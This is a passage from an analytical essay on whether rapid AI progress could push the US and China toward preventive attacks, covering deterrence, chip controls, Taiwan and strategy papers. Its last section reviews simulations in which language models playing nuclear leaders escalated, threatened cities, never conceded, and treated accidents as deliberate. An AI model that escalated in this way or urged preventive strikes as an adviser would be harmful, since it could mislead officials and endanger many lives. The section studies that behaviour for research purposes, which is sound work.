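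But a 10% growth gap still shifts power slowly by the standards of Powell's model. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power, a 10% gap moves that chance by at most 2.5 percentage points a year. A one-year shift of that size would make war unavoidable only if fighting destroyed less than about 2.4% of what was at stake. If fighting would destroy more than that, war would be unavoidable only if the dominant state expected the gap to last, or expected AI to affect military strength much more than output.

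When the dominant state accelerates, the parity window disappears and the challenger loses ground. Under the same assumption about winning, the challenger's chance of winning a war falls from 40% to 29% in five years. According to WordDisk's *Power Transition Theory*, Beckley thinks great powers can fight even when no transition looks likely, because a rising state may turn violent once it sees it will fall short. If he is right, this path is more dangerous than a boom in the challenger's own growth. Lee's work is more reassuring, because a state that is already weaker will rarely have a plan for quick victory, though it might still think it could win a limited war close to home.

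Whether this path avoids parity also depends on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, the five-year American burst would take the United States out of the parity window. At purchasing power parity, China's output is 134% of America's, already beyond the window. The same burst would lower that figure to 81%, back inside the window, and the two countries would stay there if they then grew at the same rate.

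Among the paths that reach parity, the parity window is shortest when the dominant state's growth speeds up first and the challenger's later. If rapid change is the danger, however, this path is the worst of them. The ratio moves more than two and a half times as far as it does under steady catch-up, and each side has a period of fearing decline, the challenger for five years and the dominant state for the next seven. The path is plausible if American firms lead in AI research but Chinese firms can copy them and use the technology in a much larger manufacturing base. Parity would then arrive in about ten years, close to the date that present growth rates imply, so a forecast could correctly predict when China will catch up but miss the rapid change and fears of decline along the way.

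The greatest danger on this path may also lie outside the parity window. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, the data archive for a study of preventive conflict, reports the study's finding that such conflict is more likely when the two states start out very unequal, and that transitions in which a rising state approaches and passes parity are not especially dangerous. The study deals partly with states just acquiring nuclear weapons, so the finding may not apply to China, which already has them. If it does, the riskiest moment would come when the challenger began to catch up. The dominant state would still have two and a half times the challenger's output, and the challenger would need between four and five years to reach 80% of the dominant state's output.

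## Strategic analyses of preventive attack over AI

How dangerous a faster transition would be depends on how leaders respond when power shifts quickly. There has been no war over AI to study, so analysts have tried to work out what a government would have to believe before it attacked a rival to stop its AI programme. They usually use "preventive attack" to cover more than preventive war, including missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers.

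### When leaders might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the RAND framework:

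- The expected shift in power. AGI creates the most pressure if leaders expect it to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect this to happen fast and be hard to reverse. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up.
- How well an attack would work. An AI programme that depends on a few huge data centres is easier to stop than one spread over many sites.
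- What an attack would cost. The attacker has to believe it can avoid a general war.
- Whether conflict seems inevitable. Leaders have more reason to attack if they expect the rival to fight them later, or to make extreme demands once it is stronger.

A simple calculation shows how these variables interact. Suppose a government thinks that being subjugated by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war. It puts the chance of subjugation at p if it does nothing. An attack has a chance s of preventing this, but also a chance q of starting a nuclear war. Attacking lowers the total risk of disaster only if

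q < ps / (1 − p(1 − s)).

| Chance of subjugation without an attack | Nuclear risk worth running if the attack has a 10% chance of working | Nuclear risk worth running if it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 12.5% | 1.4% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 90% | 47% | 73% |

The 12.5% row is based on three claims that Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think America's rivals may doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival. A government that gave each claim even odds would put the chance of subjugation at 12.5%. It would then attack only if it thought nuclear war very unlikely to follow. Real governments would also consider the lives and trade lost in a war that stayed conventional, which lowers every figure in the table.

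Beliefs about AI affect the decision to attack more than the target's vulnerability does. A government nearly certain that it will be subjugated would accept almost even odds of nuclear war for a 10% chance of preventing its subjugation. Clark points out that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, although keeping leaders ignorant is also dangerous.

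### The argument that the danger is high

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would not tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival kept control of its AI, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power that cancelled out everyone else's nuclear weapons. If it lost control, the AI could endanger every country. Either way, other states would have reason to sabotage the project before it produced superintelligence, by disrupting model training or, in the extreme case, bombing data centres.

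Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would openly bid for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

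They mention two precedents for preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, even though the United States was far stronger in nuclear weapons than its rival both times.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and other governments understand this, those governments have a strong motive to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman therefore see a problem of trust, in which each side would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but only if it could be confident that the other was holding back too. Their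 argument is hard to reject for anyone who accepts both premises, but a government that thought its rival did not take superintelligence seriously might still hope to race without provoking an attack.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks rapid change in AI weakens the usual reasons for expecting peace. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, he notes that the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and get used to talking to each other. But the balance in AI could change within weeks or months, so a government might believe it had very little time to act.

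Rendall and colleagues add that a race increases the risk of losing control of AI, because hurried developers spend less time on safety. That risk gives states a motive for attack that power transition theory does not include. A government might want to stop even a friendly country from building superintelligence if it thought an accident there would be a global catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would permit narrowly targeted airstrikes for this purpose once diplomacy had failed, and would require them to stop when the threat was gone. The country under attack might not believe that its rivals were worried only about safety.

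### Doubts about whether an attack would work

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

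The claim that leaders will not take AI seriously now looks weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying that whoever wins at AI wins. But a president can think the race is important without believing that the loser faces subjugation, and only that belief would justify the larger risks in the table.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on alternatives to MAIM, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says he thinks an attack would probably fail. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he doubts that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He also thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no obvious threshold would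 mark the last chance to act.

The number of targets is a good argument against trying to end a rival's programme, but a government might settle for delaying it. Covert sabotage could do this with less risk, because the victim might not know whom to blame. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, notes in the Perry World House collection that attacks small enough to hide are hard to deter, although they tend to do less damage. A state that relied on them would have to keep repeating them, and each attack would risk exposure.

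Mazarr's point about small steps is only partly reassuring. If AI improves gradually, no single announcement is likely to cause panic, but in Krainin's bargaining model, a long series of small shifts in power can justify a war that no single shift would. Small steps can also follow one another quickly. A gradual spread of AI to both countries would help more, because neither would expect to fall permanently behind.

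Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid suspicion, and a mistake could start a war. The draft treaty tries to reduce this risk by stating in advance when force is acceptable. A written rule might prevent some mistakes, but governments would still have to find out whether a rival had broken it.

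China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could follow closely behind the United States, copy American advances and try to make better use of them. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to exploit. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on Chinese officials' thinking, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. Their view could change if the United States made a sudden breakthrough.

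### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

According to LawAI, the most important question is whether AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence, not which country develops it first. A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has much less reason to fear a rival with better AI, and so much less reason to risk a war to stop that rival.

James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that deterrence would hold. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks both are very unlikely.

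A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers on land, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could make this possible by creating a "transparent ocean", where submarines could no longer hide, and by tracking every mobile launcher. Fearon replies that even excellent tracking would leave thousands of uncertain steps, from sensors to missiles, which nobody could test together beforehand.

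Suppose the attacker had to destroy 200 separate targets and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each. It would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it would succeed about 82% of the time, which leaves nearly a one in five chance of retaliation. The chances might not be independent, because a new method of tracking submarines could work on all of them or on none. But then the attacker would be risking its cities on a method it had never tried in war.

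The defender could also respond by adding decoys and more launchers, or by moving its missile submarines to large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. A cyberattack might disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. Governments can also keep the most important systems disconnected from other networks.

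Missile defence faces similar difficulties. The defender has to stop nearly every warhead, while the attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a small bomb smuggled into a city. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon accepts that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds, but he considers that fanciful.

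Some of these countermeasures are themselves dangerous. If a government found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports, the discovery could start the war the bomb was meant to deter. Countermeasures also take time. If AI let a state develop a new way to detect submarines in two years while its rival needed five to respond, the rival would be exposed for three years. Fearon recognizes that such delays matter and that racing to restore deterrence would bring risks, but he thinks leaders would seldom see enough advantage in a first strike to attempt one.

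RAND (2018) held workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security, and its report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that a system for finding nuclear weapons could be dangerous even if it did not work, because a rival only has to believe it is capable. The report added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent soon can still use it. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state in that position might let machines decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

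AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) advise the American military to use AI for deception and for fielding large numbers of weapons. Both make it harder for an enemy to find the targets that matter.

If Fearon is right, overtaking matters much less between nuclear powers than Organski thought. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. That makes conquest unlikely, but war is still possible over a place both sides care about, such as Taiwan. Nuclear weapons might also be of limited use to a government that feared economic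 decline or political interference rather than invasion.

### The likely attacker and the importance of parity

In most of these analyses, the attacker is a state that expects to fall behind, whether or not it is the dominant state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates nearly all remote work and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the two governments agree on inspections that apply mainly to the United States. The agreement slows American development and perhaps gives China a share of the economic benefits.

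In this scenario the challenger has the preventive motive, and the danger does not depend on parity. The danger begins when one government expects the other to succeed and lasts until an attack could no longer change the outcome.

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a government trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The leader might also have better weapons and expect to suffer less from retaliation. It would be attacking because it feared that a rival was about to catch up. This is closer to Levy's picture of a dominant state that attacks while it still can, although its lead might be only months old.

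Faster progress strengthens the motive for preventive attack in the RAND framework, but it leaves less time to notice and stop a rival's programme. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. Very fast progress could therefore be safer than moderately fast progress, but only if it surprised the state that was falling behind.

### Denying a rival computing power

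A state can also try to hold back a rival's AI without using force. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips for years, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington was not fully committed to a race.

By contrast, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These companies had been able to use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases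 to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

How much this would lengthen the American lead depends on how much each release improves. If each yearly Moonshot model improved as much as two half-yearly ones, its newest model would be about three months older on average, and the lead would grow by about three months and then stop growing. If each improved only as much as one half-yearly model, Moonshot would lose about half a year of progress every year. Better algorithms, smuggling or Chinese-made chips could reduce the loss.

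A longer lead might make the United States less afraid of being overtaken, and so less likely to attack. But the rule could also make China more dissatisfied in Organski's sense, because it uses American control of a key technology to limit what Chinese companies can rent in other countries. No study has yet measured whether chip controls have this effect. The best-known cautionary case is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil. But Japan was already at war in China and needed the oil to keep fighting, whereas China's economy can grow without the best AI chips.

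Controls are probably most dangerous if they work so well that the lead over China looks permanent. The RAND framework calls this a durable first-mover advantage, which is one of the conditions that make an attack more likely. If China expects to close a lead of a few months, it has a reason to wait and invest instead.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A blockade or invasion could slow American AI without an attack on American territory. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the effect would be small at first and grow as they became outdated.

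If chip controls keep Chinese companies from buying or renting the best Taiwanese-made chips, a war that stopped production would hurt them less and American companies more. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller compares this sort of exchange to giving up a rook to take an opponent's queen, and says a state losing the AI race might accept it. China would still suffer greatly from the war itself and from the loss of ordinary chips, which its factories need.

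*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States make more high-end chips at home. This would reduce the gain from attacking Taiwan, but factories take years to build, and Beijing might attack sooner if it expected the opportunity to disappear. Beijing might also conclude that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

A war seems more likely to start over Taiwan than with an attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, because the Taiwan dispute already exists and neither government would have to decide to fight over AI alone. Fearon notes that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion, though the United States could disperse and hide those forces to make them harder to hit. Once such a war had begun, either side might also attack the other's AI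 industry.

### Surviving the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the AI race or slowing it down. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The idea comes from the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike made striking first less attractive.

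Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. Under it, the United States would also keep up in AI and learn more about China's progress.

These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI programmes remaining vulnerable. The disagreement also affects where to build data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and the threat of one would be more believable. Mueller mentions placing them near civilians instead, which would make an attack seem more likely to escalate. Dispersed and well-protected sites avoid that choice but cost more, and Mueller expects private companies to resist the expense if they see no need for it.

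In the calculation above, a government unsure whether it faces subjugation accepts only about a third as much nuclear risk when an attack's chance of success falls from 30% to 10%. The lower chance does much less to restrain a government convinced that it faces subjugation, and resilience could even add to its fears by making the rival's AI harder to stop. Such a government would need some reason to believe it could survive losing the race.

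Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise faces an extreme form of the commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country made far richer and stronger by AI, and a later president might have different aims. They discuss ways to make the promise more credible, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. An imperfect promise would be enough if it lowered a rival's fear to the point where attacking no longer seemed worthwhile, and it could be temporary if the rival expected to catch up.

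## Simulated crises with language models and human players

Researchers can also study how players respond to a shift in power by putting them in an invented crisis. The players may be people, as in a traditional war game, or language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Newer models have replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

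Payne, who works at King's College London, loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta has 347 warheads but 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The state that acted more aggressively gained territory, and one that got far enough ahead won outright. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model intended.

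At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and in 16 of them at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times: Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

These figures are alarming, but the game's rules encouraged escalation. A model that held back while its opponent escalated lost territory. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use. Mutual destruction happened only if both states chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a state that attacked alone could win. Fearon's case for deterrence instead assumes that the victim of a surprise attack could almost always retaliate.

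### Acting before the window closes

In two of his seven scenarios, Payne told the models that one state was a rising challenger and the other a declining hegemon. He told the rising state that this was "your moment to challenge the established order" and warned the declining state that looking weak would speed up its decline.

Payne reports that models argued for acting before the opportunity passed in every power-transition game, and counts this as support for the theory. There were at most six such games, since at least three of the nine games without a deadline used a different scenario. If models made this argument in only 61% of such games in the long run, it would still appear in six out of six about one time in 20. Claude played in at least five of them, so the result may mostly reflect Claude's behavior.

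More seriously, no power transition took place in the game. Payne's rules did not make the rising state stronger from one turn to the next, and combat only weakened both armies. Waiting therefore would not have helped the rising state or hurt the declining one, which removes Levy's main reason for expecting a rising state to be patient. The power shift existed only in the briefing, so when the models reasoned about a closing window, they were responding to the briefing's wording.

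The prompt's wording may have been even more leading than the published scenarios suggest. In the game it played against itself, Claude twice attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions, but the scenarios Payne prints do not contain it. The phrase may come from another part of the prompt, such as the instructions for the aggressor, or Claude may have made it up. If it was in the prompt, Claude was partly repeating Payne's wording.

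The models' training data also included writing about these theories. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to back down. A model trained on this literature could identify a scenario as a story about a rising challenger and continue it in the expected way.

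Payne responds to the criticism that he primed the models by noting that they behaved very differently when given the same text. For instance, GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, while Claude was aggressive. This is good evidence that the briefing did not determine how far each model escalated. But it doesn't rule out that the briefing prompted their reasoning about windows, because Payne found that reasoning in every power-transition game.

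The games also can't show whether rising states escalate faster than declining ones. Payne reports that "aggressors" escalated faster in the power-transition scenarios, but he gives no separate rate for the rising side. State A was the aggressor in every game, even when it was the declining hegemon.

In individual games, both rising and declining states threatened their rivals' cities. When Claude played itself, the rising state was close to defeat by the fifth turn, threatened its rival's cities on the seventh and won. In another game, Claude played a declining hegemon against GPT-5.2. On the fortieth and last turn, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but threatened its rival's cities instead. This threat was Claude's most extreme action in 10 of its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. At most six of the 14 were in power-transition games, so Claude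 made the threat at least four times without a story about rising and declining powers.

A better test would use neutral names for the two states and write the shift in power into the rules. One state's forces might grow by 2% a turn in some games and by 10% in others. If the models received no briefing about historic moments and still attacked earlier when growth was faster, that would be evidence that the speed itself led to earlier attacks.

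### What deadlines did

One comparison in Payne's games bears more closely on the question of speed. Twelve games had a deadline, set between turns 12 and 20, when whoever held more territory would win. The other nine could last 40 turns. The table gives each model's average action on Payne's scale and its record against the other two models.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
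|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A deadline made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive but barely changed the other two models. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Near the end of a contest over mineral deposits, its reasoning was that nuclear weapons were extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat, which is the logic of preventive war.

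The timing also resembles Krainin's model, in which a state may stay at peace for years and attack only when an expected loss is close. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

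However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, defeat would mean the end of the player's government. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A deadline is also a poor model of economic growth. It sets a known last turn, after which nobody can retaliate, whereas a government falling behind in AI would probably not know when its last chance to act was.

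### A change in power or a change in aims?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) separated two things that Payne's briefings combined. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. At first each side set its own aims, and the two states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The two sides again avoided war, this time without any nuclear demonstrations.

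In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

This is roughly what Organski would have predicted. More power gave Red a better opportunity to fight, but Red fought only when it also wanted to change the status quo. The evidence is limited, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and the change in power was small. The change was also already complete when the crisis began, so Blue never had to decide whether to attack before Red got its new weapons. The games therefore did not test the motive for preventive war.

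League and Dawson think the aims a game sets may matter more than a model's own tendencies. They don't claim to have shown this, because their games also differed from Payne's in letting the models make any move instead of picking from a list. A list that puts 11 conventional attacks and pressures next to 10 nuclear options might lead models to treat nuclear weapons as an ordinary choice.

Other simulations have produced less extreme results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and aimed at military targets. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining amid severe damage. All 21 of Payne's games had a clear winner, but under his rules whoever held more territory at the end won. Given how much the results differ, the design of a game probably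 explains a good deal of what its players do.

### Language models as advisers

Such games are more useful as evidence about AI advisers. As Payne notes, nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war, but armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. An official might ask a model whether to act before a rival's AI programme succeeds. If the official describes the window for action as closing, the model may argue fluently for acting at once, and the official could mistake that argument for independent support.

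GPT-5.2's behaviour also shows that a model can look safe in one set of tests and be dangerous in another. Payne suspects that its usual restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that this training raises the pressure needed to make it escalate but doesn't rule escalation out. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Whatever the cause, a government that tested an AI adviser only on crises without deadlines would learn little about how it behaves when time is short.

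The models also handled accidents badly, and accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. In his prompts, Payne invited the models to consider telling their opponent that an action had been unintended, but none did. They also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, an adviser that reasoned this way could turn a malfunction into a war, particularly if events were moving too fast for anyone to check its advice.

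Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to end wars and tolerate defeat, partly because future models will learn from what they write. That might help if the training texts are the problem. If League and Dawson are right about the importance of aims, officials would do better to examine the goals they give a model. They could also ask the model the same question several times, with and without a deadline or any mention of decline, to see whether its advice changes.

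### What the games say about people

Panda and Reddie argue that a contest between language models should not be treated as a war game. People run war games to study human judgement under pressure, including how players argue within a team and which intelligence they choose to ignore, whereas a game between models provides data about models.

They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing the threat. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, whose records rarely reach a model's training data. A model could therefore learn much more about how leaders threaten each other than about why they hold back.

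History is also evidence against reading Payne's results as a forecast of human behaviour. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of such crises, the chance of both the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ending without nuclear use would have been about one in 400. Payne suggests that the world may have been lucky so far. Luck could plausibly explain those outcomes if the risk were 20% or 30% per crisis, but hardly if it were 95%.

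Direct comparisons with human players give similar results. Payne cites *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and language models. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. This last failure matters because power transition theory expects a dominant state to treat a satisfied rising state quite differently from a dissatisfied one.

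Human players and models may still produce some of the same results. The RUSI article reports that tabletop exercises supported one finding from its AI simulations, that nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are "critical but not existential". Being overtaken economically might fit that description better than an invasion would. But the reported agreement is one analyst's reading of both the exercises and the simulations, and the same assumptions could have shaped both.

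War games with human players have weaknesses too. League and Dawson point out that players are pushed towards action because they have come to play a game and want to do something. The human experts in Lamparth's comparison may therefore have been more aggressive than real officials would be, which would make the gap between officials and models even wider than the one between the experts and models. Most war games are also too small to separate the effect of one change from differences between the players.

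*Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI and deterrence by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the worry that AI could change how governments see the balance of power and so lead to unintended escalation. A test with human players would give everyone the same crisis and change only the forecast. Some would be told that a rival's AI would let it overtake them in five years, and others that this would take 20.

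Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20% of players attacked when the shift was slow and 30% when it was fast, a researcher would need about 290 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If players made decisions in teams, each group would need about 290 teams. Language models could play that many games quickly and cheaply, but researchers would still need to check their answers against people's.
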